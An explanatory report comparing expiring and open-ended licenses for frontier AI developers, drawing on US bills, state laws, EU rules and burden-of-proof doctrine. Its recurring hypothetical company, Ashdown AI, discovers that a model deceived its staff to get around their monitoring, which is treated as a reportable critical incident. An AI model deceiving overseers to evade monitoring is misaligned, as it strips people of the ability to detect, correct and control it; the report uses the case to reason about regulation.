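# Fixed-term and open-ended licenses for frontier AI

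## What is the difference between a license that expires and one that does not?

A license is official permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. Governments license pilots, broadcasters and nuclear reactors, and some lawmakers want to license the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had already proposed such licenses when Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, wrote *Licensing Frontier AI Development* for the legal site Lawfare in January 2024. Smith (2024) considered which activities a license could cover and what conditions it could carry, but left open how long it should last.

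A fixed-term license ends on a set date unless the regulator renews it. An open-ended license has no end date and lasts until the holder surrenders it or the regulator suspends or revokes it. Both can impose the same day-to-day rules on the holder. They differ in what happens if nobody acts, which lawyers and policy analysts call the default outcome. A fixed-term license lapses, while an open-ended license continues.

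Other industries have used both kinds of license for decades, though their experience may not fully apply to frontier AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on outside supervision of AI companies, argues that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need statutes, including licensing laws. It also warns that the existing mechanisms it draws on developed within single countries, for slower technologies and for risks that people could describe in advance and mostly undo.

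### The life of a license

The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text), which sets the ground rules for US federal agencies, defines "license" broadly to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and any "other form of permission". A law requiring agency approval for each new AI model before release would therefore create licenses even if it never used the word.

Government pressure can have a similar effect without a license. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes two events of June 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls to withdraw two Anthropic models from the public, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Yet an executive order of June 2 had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Under this arrangement, a company's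 permission has no fixed term, and there are no published grounds for losing it.

To get a formal license, a company applies and shows that it meets the legal requirements. If the regulator is satisfied, it grants the license, usually with conditions that the holder must meet for as long as the license is in force. For AI, Smith suggested security measures to stop rivals from stealing a model, regular evaluations during training, testing before release, and monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs after release. The regulator then inspects the holder by reading its reports, visiting its premises or running its own tests, and may amend the conditions during the license.

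A license that expires runs for a set period, called its term. Renewal extends it for a further term, and the renewal review decides whether the holder gets one. A legislature can make that review as simple as a form and a fee or as demanding as a complete new application. Under the Administrative Procedure Act's rule of timely renewal, a holder who files a proper renewal application on time keeps its license for a continuing activity until the agency reaches a final decision, even if the end date passes first.

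Suspension temporarily halts the permission without ending the license, while revocation ends a license that is still in force. Regulators normally have both powers under either design, so a regulator that discovers a danger three months into a two-year term need not wait for the license to expire. The same Act generally requires a US agency to first give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to show or achieve compliance, except in cases of willful conduct or where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise.

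A regulator can end an open-ended license against the holder's will only by revoking it. With a fixed-term license, the regulator can also refuse to renew it. The burden of proof, which is the duty to persuade the decision-maker, may fall on a different party in a renewal decision than in a revocation.

### Frontier models, frontier developers and safety cases

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the leading American examples. The definition is relative, so a model can drop out of the category when newer ones overtake it.

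Legislators have wanted a firmer line, and most have based it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53, a transparency law that requires no license, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. Those whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold, while the European Union presumes systemic risk from 10^25 operations and lets developers rebut the presumption.

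A licensing law that used this threshold of 10^26 operations would soon cover the wrong models. Maldonado notes that the first model to cross it, Grok 3, appeared in February 2025, and that the research group Epoch AI projects over 200 notable models above it by 2030. Yet some of the best models stay below it. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, the company's frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN, a reader on the forum LessWrong, added that this figure includes reinforcement learning. The executive order of June 2026 instead directed three agencies to set the threshold with a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities, as the law firm McDermott explains in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

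A company covered by the licensing scheme has to give the regulator reason to trust its system. Many proposals rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety frameworks.

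*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: the argument, the evidence, the objective (that the system is safe enough) and the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. Suppose a developer argues that its model will not help a novice build a biological weapon. The evidence is test results, and the scope is a model that has content filters and that customers can reach only through the developer's servers. If the developer later drops the filters or lets people download the model, the safety case no longer applies.

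A safety case can go out of date while the license that rests on it is still valid. Feakins and colleagues criticize research on AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment. Engineers in older industries start a safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. An expiry date or a standing duty to keep the safety case current can make an AI developer update it, but either could produce what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided.

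### What an AI license could cover

Smith divided the making of a frontier system into three stages: assembling the computing hardware, training the model and deploying it. A government could require one license before any work begins and attach conditions to every later stage, or it could license each stage separately. In Smith's example of separate licenses, Microsoft would hold one for its data centers, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model in one of them and a third to offer the model to customers. A government could also license deployment alone and make approval depend on how the developer had trained the model. Smith thought regulating only deployment would leave a gap, because thieves could steal a dangerous model from a poorly secured data center before anyone applied to release it.

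Apart from the data center, an AI license could attach to a developer, a training run, a model or a deployment.

A developer license permits a company to train and offer frontier models in general. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. They are writing about regulation as a whole, but their argument would also apply to licensing. A developer license outlasts any one model, so whether it expires matters a great deal.

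A license for a training run permits one large computation and ends when the run finishes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would not work in very large runs without a cryptographic license, which the developer would get by passing an audit. A license's term can also be measured in computation instead of time. Under the "offline licensing" that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out, a chip performs a fixed amount of computation and then stops until its owner obtains a new license.

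A model license approves one trained model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three frontier AI bills before Congress, and one of them, the MONITOR Act, would require this kind of approval before release. A law that licenses models this way has to define when a modified model counts as a new one. Otherwise, a developer could keep relying on an old approval through a long series of updates.

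A deployment license approves a model for a particular use or group of users, so the same model might need one license for hospitals and another for the general public. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a license based on that definition would not cover a model that a company used only internally.

### One developer, two licenses

An invented company, Ashdown AI, shows how the two designs work over three years. Ashdown receives a developer license on March 1, 2027, and releases a new leading model every March and September. Both designs require it to keep its safety case current. Its other conditions follow the timing in SB 53: it must publish a report with each new model, review its safety framework at least once a year, and report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. On May 10, 2028, Ashdown's staff discover such an incident.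 A model has deceived them to get around their monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke such behavior and in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

In the first version of the story, the license lasts two years, and the law requires the holder to apply for renewal six months before it expires. In the second version, the license has no end date.

| Date | Two-year license | Open-ended license |
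|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | Regulator grants a license that runs to March 1, 2029 | Regulator grants a license with no end date |
| By March 1, 2028 | Ashdown completes its yearly framework review | Ashdown completes its yearly framework review |
| By May 25, 2028 | Ashdown reports the incident; regulator may move to suspend or revoke | Ashdown reports the incident; regulator may move to suspend or revoke |
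| September 1, 2028 | Ashdown must apply for renewal | Nobody has to act |
| March 1, 2029 | Regulator's decision falls due; approval starts a second term | License continues without a decision |
| March 1, 2030 | One year of the second term remains | License continues without a decision |

Ashdown does the same routine work under both licenses. It files the same incident report, and the regulator has the same emergency powers when the report arrives. But if the regulator finds the report worrying but inconclusive and opens no proceeding, the matter can end there under the open-ended license. Under the two-year license it can come up again within months, because Ashdown has to reapply and the regulator can ask, before approving the application, what the company did about the deception.

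The two kinds of license also differ in what happens when the company or the regulator fails to act. If Ashdown forgets to apply for renewal, its two-year license ends on March 1, 2029, and it must stop training and offering frontier models. If Ashdown applies on time and the regulator falls behind, a timely renewal rule like the American one keeps the license in force until the regulator decides. A long enough delay could make a two-year license nearly open-ended.

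The evidence in a renewal review can also go out of date before the regulator decides. By the time its renewal application is due, Ashdown has released three successors to the model it offered when it won the license, and it is about to release a fourth when the decision is due. Unless the regulator asks for updates, it will be judging evidence about a model that Ashdown is already replacing.

A legislature could also require periodic safety reviews for a licensee whose license has no end date. Ashdown would then have to produce fresh evidence at fixed intervals, but a missed or unsatisfactory review would not end its license unless the regulator acted.

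### The case for each design

The main argument for expiry is that it forces a re-examination even when nobody has complained and the regulator has other priorities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* supports renewal because an authority can approve or deny it based on current levels of risk, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that an authority can in effect revoke a time-limited license by declining to issue another. Both papers discuss chips that would enforce the limit automatically, which is much stricter than a legal license that remains valid while a renewal application is pending.

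The main argument for an open-ended license is that it provides stability with less administrative work. A developer can build data centers and sign long contracts without facing an expiry date, and neither it nor the regulator spends months on a renewal review that finds nothing wrong. Discussing licensing in general, Smith warned that excessive regulatory burdens could entrench a handful of powerful companies. Repeated renewals would probably burden smaller companies most.

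An open-ended license can still be demanding. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a certificate that lasts as a "continuing state". Regulators could suspend or revoke it if a serious incident occurs, if they find the evidence inaccurate or incomplete, if the system changes beyond its approved scope, or if they change the policy thresholds. A developer could therefore lose permission at any time, but only if someone notices the problem and acts on it.

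## Do any frontier AI laws or proposals set an expiry date?

No American or European law in force requires a frontier developer to hold a license that expires. Several proposals would require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model, but they cover how to get permission in much more detail than how long it lasts. The dates in frontier AI bills mostly apply to company filings, outside assessments and emergency orders.

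### Model bills and blueprints

Some of the earliest detailed plans came from advocacy groups. The Washington-based Center for AI Policy wrote model bills in 2024 and 2025, hoping that members of Congress would adopt all or part of them. According to *RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, the 2024 bill included hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, whistleblower protections, and emergency powers against imminent AI threats.

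Under the 2025 version, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act, a developer would get a permit based on an independent private audit, and a dedicated government office would run the system (Center for AI Policy, *Model Legislation*, 2025). The Center's announcement does not specify how long a permit would last. An audit describes a company and its models on a particular date, so a permit based on one needs a rule for when the developer must commission the next, such as every year, with every new model, or only when the regulator asks.

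ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, has published a short brief for American lawmakers. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes an independent agency that would issue three kinds of license:

- A training license would allow a developer to train a model with more than 10^25 operations. The applicant would have to submit a plan for managing the risks, including procedures for shutting the system down.
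- A compute license would allow a cloud provider or data center to run hardware capable of more than 10^17 operations per second. The holder would have to track its hardware and verify who its customers are.
- An application license would allow a company to build a product on a licensed model for purposes and sectors that it declares in advance. Approval would be automatic for a product much like one already licensed, as long as its capabilities had not grown significantly.

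The brief sets no term for any of the three and does not mention renewal. The only fixed terms it proposes are staggered terms of office for the agency's commissioners. A separate AI Security Board could order the shutdown of a dangerous model or application at any time.

The lack of a fixed term matters most for the compute license. A training license ends with its training run, but a data center can operate for many years and change its customers, chips and security staff. A facility exactly at ControlAI's threshold would need about three years of continuous work to perform 10^25 operations, so a single training run could outlast a two-year license. The application license partly makes up for the lack of renewal because ControlAI wants it to keep modified models in compliance, particularly when their capabilities improve, but a product that never changed would have no scheduled review by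 the regulator.

### The FRONTIER Act's yearly disclosure statement

The FRONTIER Act is the bill with the most detailed timetable. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, describes the bill as the draft's "frontier-oversight core". *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill's entry on the legislation tracker LegiScan, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The House referred the bill to committee on July 23, 2026.

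The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text dated July 22, sorts companies into three groups. It defines a frontier developer as SB 53 does, by a threshold of 10^26 operations. Over the previous 36 months, a large frontier developer has also taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Each larger group has the duties of the group below it, plus additional ones.

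Section 4(k) contains the bill's closest equivalent to an expiring license. A large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file with the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. The developer must renew the statement every year, or sooner if it transfers ownership of a frontier model or the information in the statement changes materially.

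The statement covers the company's names and addresses, three points of contact, and its owners, but nothing about safety. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50 percent. The Under Secretary publishes a list of the companies that have filed and charges fees to cover the cost of the system.

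Renewal therefore means updating a form and paying a fee. The text gives the Under Secretary no procedure for refusing a complete and truthful statement, even if the company's latest model is worrying. But a company that let its statement lapse would break the law if it kept operating its models. It would face a penalty of $10,000 a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance.

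Whether the statement is a license depends on the definition. The Administrative Procedure Act counts registrations as licenses, and filing the statement is a condition of lawful operation, but nobody in government decides whether to approve it. A legislature could turn the filing into a renewal review by requiring evidence of safety on the form and giving the Under Secretary the power to reject filings. Under the July text, private assessors examine safety separately from the yearly filing.

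### Assessments every six months

The bill would require a very large frontier developer to hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the Under Secretary has licensed to examine AI companies. The organization would judge whether the developer's safety framework, governance and monitoring achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as reducing the risks enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh them.

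The assessor decides how often to report, based on how severe the risks are and how fast they are changing, but must report at least every six months. Each report goes to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company then has 14 days to explain to the assessor how it will carry out any recommended corrections, and the assessor has another seven days to give an opinion on whether the company's response is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must send the Under Secretary its response and the assessor's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report with a summary.

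Suppose Ashdown AI, the invented company from the earlier example, has grown large enough to fall under these rules. It releases a leading model every March and September, so twice-yearly reports would give roughly one report per model. But if the assessor reports in late February, a model released in March might wait until August for its first scheduled report.

The bill has two ways to close that gap. The assessor must send a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that new information, emerging capabilities or changes to a model have invalidated an earlier favorable finding. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, including after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification. Ashdown's discovery in May 2028 that a model had deceived its staff would count as such an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points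 out that the definition in the Great American AI Act had left out this kind of deception. Ashdown would have to report the incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to believe it had occurred, and the Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment without waiting for the next report.

Under the bill, an unfavorable assessment does not cause any permission to expire. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for a company that refuses to hire an assessor, denies it access or misleads the Under Secretary about the results. It does not list an unfavorable finding as a punishable violation, although the Under Secretary must write regulations on when corrective action becomes mandatory. An assessor that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an emergency order.

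In this respect the assessments resemble periodic safety reviews under an open-ended license.

### Assessors whose methods go out of date

The July text formally licenses only the assessors. To get a license, an organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan. The plan must cover the organization's tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep those methods up to date as frontier models change. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate before issuing the license.

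The bill gives this license no end date, but the Under Secretary must revoke it on finding that the assessor's plan is materially misleading, that the assessor has departed from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, that it has lost its independence, or that it has neglected its statutory duties. The Under Secretary must also revoke the license on finding that models the assessor verified have failed to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, unless the assessor identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make.

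The Under Secretary must also revoke an assessor's license if new technology makes the assessor's methods obsolete for verifying that catastrophic risks are acceptably low. An assessor that has broken no rule could therefore lose its license because its tests were no longer adequate for newer AI models. This condition is unusual for an open-ended license, since regulators typically look for misconduct or a failure to meet requirements.

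Like an expiry date, the provision prevents an approval from lasting indefinitely on old evidence. It also avoids an arbitrary deadline, since a method might become obsolete after four months or remain sound for five years. Its weakness is that the text sets no date on which the Under Secretary must examine each assessor's methods, so revocation depends on a complaint, a failure or an official's initiative. The bill does allow expert panels to advise on revoking licenses, and the Under Secretary's general power to make rules for the licensing system might be broad enough to add a fixed term.

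The same approach could work for developers. A law could require a regulator to revoke a developer's open-ended license once the tests behind its safety case no longer measured the risks of its current models. The July text has no such provision because it does not license developers.

### Emergency orders that expire

The FRONTIER Act also sets time limits on government orders to stop a developer. If the Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that the development, release or internal use of a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can issue a provisional order to suspend or restrict it. That order lapses within 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding for each renewal, based on the facts at that time.

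If the Secretary does nothing, the restriction ends and the developer may resume, whereas under a fixed-term license inaction would end the developer's permission. The Secretary must lift an order earlier if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without it.

Replacing the model would not usually free the developer from an order because, unless the Secretary provides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights. Anyone bound by an order who violates it could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, a thousand times the penalty for a lapsed disclosure statement. Willful violations could also lead to prison.

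### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December, and Trahan had put forward a revised version. The July text would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about frontier risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. In the clearest change, the revised bill does not override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. Obernolte, who led the original, is not formally a sponsor of the new bill. The revision still relies on independent assessors and allows the government to block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

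The MONITOR Act comes closer to licensing in the ordinary sense. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced it on December 3, 2026, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Independent organizations would run the evaluations for its pre-release approvals. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime but don't mention how long an approval would last.

If approval is tied to release, a developer must return to the regulator with each new model. Ashdown would have to apply twice a year, more often than under almost any plausible fixed-term license. But an approved model can stay on the market while users find new ways to misuse it and researchers discover new flaws. An expiry date on each approval would deal with those older models, as would a duty to reassess any model still in use.

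The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

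Hashim and colleagues mention no term for permission under the SAFE draft either. Evaluators who work inside a company could in principle learn of a problem long before a renewal date. The draft's start date is more pressing. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months, or three generations of models at Ashdown's pace.

A separate Senate negotiation had produced another draft in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Unlike a license requirement, a power to block models lets the developer go ahead unless the government objects.

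### State laws that require yearly reviews

States have moved faster than Congress, but the three that have acted, California, New York and Illinois, did not choose licensing. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models early in the debate. Since then, policymakers have begun to converge on requiring companies to write and publish safety frameworks.

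According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, California's SB 53 was the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems, and it starts with transparency to build up evidence for later regulation. A large frontier developer must review its own framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also send the state a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

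The yearly review under SB 53 resembles a license renewal review, but the company reviews its own framework and decides whether to update it. If it skips the review, the California Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company would not lose a license, because SB 53 does not require one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It was amended to closely resemble California's SB 53, and it also requires large developers to review their frameworks every year. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services oversees them. Neither state's law requires a regulator to decide, on any schedule, whether a developer may continue.

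### Europe's code and its expiring certificates

The European Union treats general-purpose models and high-risk systems differently, and only the rules for high-risk systems involve certificates that expire.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to meet their duties under the AI Act. Those that do not sign it must show compliance by other means. Signatories to the code's safety chapter assess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months. They also give the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, a report on each model's risks and why they consider those risks acceptable.

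The signatory must update that report at least every six months for its most capable models. The code waives the update if the model has not changed, if the signatory will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The signatory must update the report sooner if something seriously undermines the safety argument.

A model can stay on the market even if its developer files a report late. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches the AI Act and, where necessary, demand that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. As with an open-ended license, the regulator must decide to use its powers.

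Article 44 of the EU AI Act limits how long certificates from notified bodies are valid. Notified bodies are independent organizations that European governments designate to check products before sale. Each certificate states its own period of validity, up to five years for AI in products that existing EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, and up to four years for systems in the Act's own list of high-risk uses. The provider can apply for an extension, subject to the same maximum, and the notified body must reassess the system before granting it.

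Under European law, the notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate before it expires if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not correct the problem in time. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, even if the certificate has not expired.

Few frontier developers will need such a certificate for their models. For most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, including hiring and credit scoring, providers can assess their own systems without a notified body, so there is no certificate to expire. Outside assessment mainly applies to some biometric systems and to products such as medical devices. A hospital supplier that built a diagnostic device on a frontier model might need a certificate for the device, but the company that trained the model would not need one for the model.

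Article 44 still provides a working legal text for time-limited approval of AI. Its four- and five-year terms suit products that stay on sale for a long time, but Ashdown would release eight leading models during a four-year certificate.

### The argument that America already has licensing

The formal proposals may matter less if the federal government already decides which models reach the public. In an August 2026 article, Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the Trump administration has built the functional equivalent of a licensing system. He says the administration determines the standards for new models, who gets early access and when companies may release them.

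Conner sees the June export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to partners whose participation it had shared with the government, which Conner takes as a sign that the threat was working. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. In early August, the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but declined to publish it.

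Strictly speaking, OpenAI did not receive a license, because the government had asked it to limit its launch but had not formally prohibited a wider one. The export controls on Anthropic did have legal force, but they restricted particular models after release. Conner replies that a request is no longer voluntary once the government has shown what may happen to a company that displeases it. The 12 days between OpenAI's limited launch and the reported approval support Conner's view, but one case is not enough to establish how the system treats every developer.

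Hashim and colleagues describe current practice in much the same way and write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize it. A statute could set the term, renewal procedure and grounds for withdrawal that the informal system lacks. Conner warns that a president could exploit the lack of public rules to favor a political ally or a company in which his family had invested.

Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and proposes giving the government a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains a version of this. It would make the expiring emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The limit applies only when that risk is the stated reason,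 so an official who restricted a model on another ground, such as an ordinary trade concern, could fall outside it.

### Terms and review intervals

The table lists the fixed intervals and the main triggers for review. The FRONTIER Act entries follow the text of July 22, 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | Term or interval | Who can stop the activity or end the approval |
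|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Act (Center for AI Policy, 2025) | Model bill | Permits for advanced AI | No length in the Center's announcement | Government, through emergency powers |
| ControlAI's three licenses | Policy brief | Training, computing facilities and applications | No term stated | AI Security Board can order a shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act: disclosure statement | Bill, since revised | Identity and ownership of large developers | Every year, or sooner after a material change | No power to refuse a complete and truthful statement |
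| FRONTIER Act: assessments | Bill, since revised | Safety at very large developers | At least every six months | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act: assessor's license | Bill, since revised | Permission to assess developers | No term stated | Under Secretary must revoke on listed findings, including obsolete methods |
| FRONTIER Act: emergency order | Bill, since revised | Suspension or restriction of a model | Up to 45 days if provisional; 90 days if final, renewable | Secretary of Commerce or a court |
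| MONITOR Act | Bill | Release of advanced models | Approval before release | Government can block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Internal and external deployment | Testing before deployment | Secretary of Commerce can block a release |
| California SB 53 | In force | Large developers' safety frameworks and internal use | Framework review every year; risk summary normally every three months | No license to revoke; Attorney General can seek penalties |
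| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Large developers' safety frameworks | Review every year | No license to revoke; state can seek penalties |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, in operation | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Framework assessment every 12 months; reports on leading models every six months, with exceptions | European Commission can demand restriction, withdrawal or recall |
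| EU AI Act, Article 44 | Enacted | Certificates for some high-risk systems | Up to four or five years, renewable after reassessment | Notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw |
| Informal federal approval | Executive practice | Release of frontier models | No published term | Executive branch, on unpublished grounds |

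## Who has to prove what after a license is granted?

An official who can stop a developer still has to decide what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. A model may pass most of its safety tests and fail a few, or its developer and an outside assessor may interpret the same results differently. The burden of proof settles such cases, because whoever bears it loses if the official remains unsure.

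### Producing evidence and persuading

Lawyers have used "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to come forward with evidence, and the burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker. A company can meet the first by handing over all its test results and still lose because the results do not convince the decision-maker.

Two workers' claims depended on this difference in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Andrew Ondecko had applied for disability benefits after 31 years as a coal miner. Michael Santoro had injured his back and neck at work and died within months, soon after doctors diagnosed nerve cancer. His widow blamed the injury. In both cases, judges at the Department of Labor found the evidence evenly balanced on key points and awarded benefits under the department's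 "true doubt" rule, which resolved such ties in the claimant's favor.

The Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three, holding that the person asking for an award has to persuade the judge. A claim therefore fails if the evidence is evenly balanced. The rule for ties changed while the medical evidence stayed the same.

### The American default rules

In formal hearings at US federal agencies, the Administrative Procedure Act places the burden of proof on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise (5 U.S.C. § 556(d)). The Supreme Court held in Greenwich Collieries that this means the burden of persuasion. Under an earlier ruling that the Court relied on, the proponent must show that its version is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence.

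A developer that applies for a license is the proponent of the order granting it, so the developer normally bears the burden of proof. If the license has no end date, the burden normally passes to the agency once the license takes effect, because the agency is the proponent of any order revoking it. An expiry date can return the burden to the developer, because the developer has to apply again.

The word "proponent" is somewhat ambiguous. Justice David Souter's dissent quoted two New York bar groups that had called the sentence confusing in 1945. They pointed out that if a hearing on a license application ended in a denial, the agency would seem to be the proponent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a clearer rule for its own hearings. *Burden of proof* places the burden on "the applicant or the proponent of an order" unless the presiding officer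 orders otherwise.

The congressional committees that wrote the 1946 Act did not want an agency to "stand mute and arbitrarily disbelieve credible evidence". The U.S. Supreme Court explained that once an applicant has made a prima facie case, meaning enough credible evidence to succeed if unanswered, the agency must rebut that evidence or accept it. A regulator that distrusted a well-documented safety case would need contrary evidence or a specific reason to doubt the tests.

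Section 556(d) governs formal hearings, which the Act requires only when another statute calls for a decision on the record after a hearing. The rule would not automatically apply under a licensing law that relied on informal review. Congress can assign the burden differently by statute, but the Court refused to let each agency choose for itself, so Congress would need to write it into the law if it wants developers to keep bearing the burden after they have a license.

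Section 558(c) also entitles the holder to written notice and a chance to comply before a license is revoked, unless an exception such as public safety applies. The section covers withdrawal, suspension, revocation and annulment but does not list refusal to renew. As the Act is worded, a regulator that waits for the license to expire does not have to offer the holder a chance to comply first.

For a company that changes its models often, that chance could be valuable. In the earlier example, a model deceived Ashdown AI's staff in May 2028. If Ashdown holds an open-ended license, the regulator might send its notice in June. Ashdown could then retrain the model, pass a new set of tests and replace the model altogether in September. It could argue that it had achieved compliance, and the regulator would have to find evidence about the new model. At a renewal review with the burden on the holder,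 Ashdown would instead have to persuade the regulator that the new model did not share the fault. The public-safety exception would let the regulator act against an open-ended license immediately, but the regulator would still bear the burden of proof.

### Term and burden are separate choices

Fixed-term licenses tend to put the burden of proof on the holder and open-ended licenses tend to put it on the regulator, but a legislature can assign the burden to either party under either type of license.

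| | Licensee must persuade | Regulator must persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring license | The holder applies again and proves that it is safe. Inconclusive evidence ends the license, and so does a failure to apply. | The holder applies again, and the regulator must renew unless it proves the holder unsafe. Inconclusive evidence preserves the license, but a failure to apply ends it. |
| Open-ended license | The holder proves that it is safe whenever the law or the regulator demands proof. Inconclusive evidence ends the license, but it continues if nobody demands proof. | The regulator opens a case and proves the holder unsafe. Inconclusive evidence leaves the license in force, and so does inaction. |

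An expiry date determines what happens when nobody acts, while the burden of proof determines what happens when both sides have acted and neither has proved its case. A two-year license that the regulator must renew unless it can prove danger would protect the public if the regulator forgot about a developer. It would do little if nobody could establish whether the developer was safe, because the regulator would still have to renew the license.

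A license can also fall between two cells of the table. American broadcasters came to enjoy a renewal expectancy, an advantage at renewal based on their past record. Such an expectancy makes an expiring license more secure for its holder without formally moving the burden of proof. An open-ended license could be made less secure if a serious incident automatically required the holder to prove that it had solved the problem.

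### A hundred licensees

A hypothetical example shows the errors that can result from placing the burden of proof on either side. A regulator oversees 100 licensees and knows that 10 are unsafe, but not which ones. The evidence correctly settles 60 percent of cases among both safe and unsafe licensees. The remaining 40 cases, 4 unsafe licensees and 36 safe ones, are unresolved.

If the regulator must show that a licensee is unsafe, all 40 keep their licenses, including the 4 unsafe ones. If licensees must show that they are safe, all 40 lose their licenses, including the 36 safe ones. Putting the burden on licensees is better only if letting an unsafe licensee continue does more than nine times as much harm as wrongly stopping a safe one, because it stops nine safe companies for each unsafe one.

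The table varies the two inputs.

| Unsafe licensees per 100 | Cases the evidence settles | Unsafe licensees that continue if the regulator must persuade | Safe licensees that stop if licensees must persuade | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
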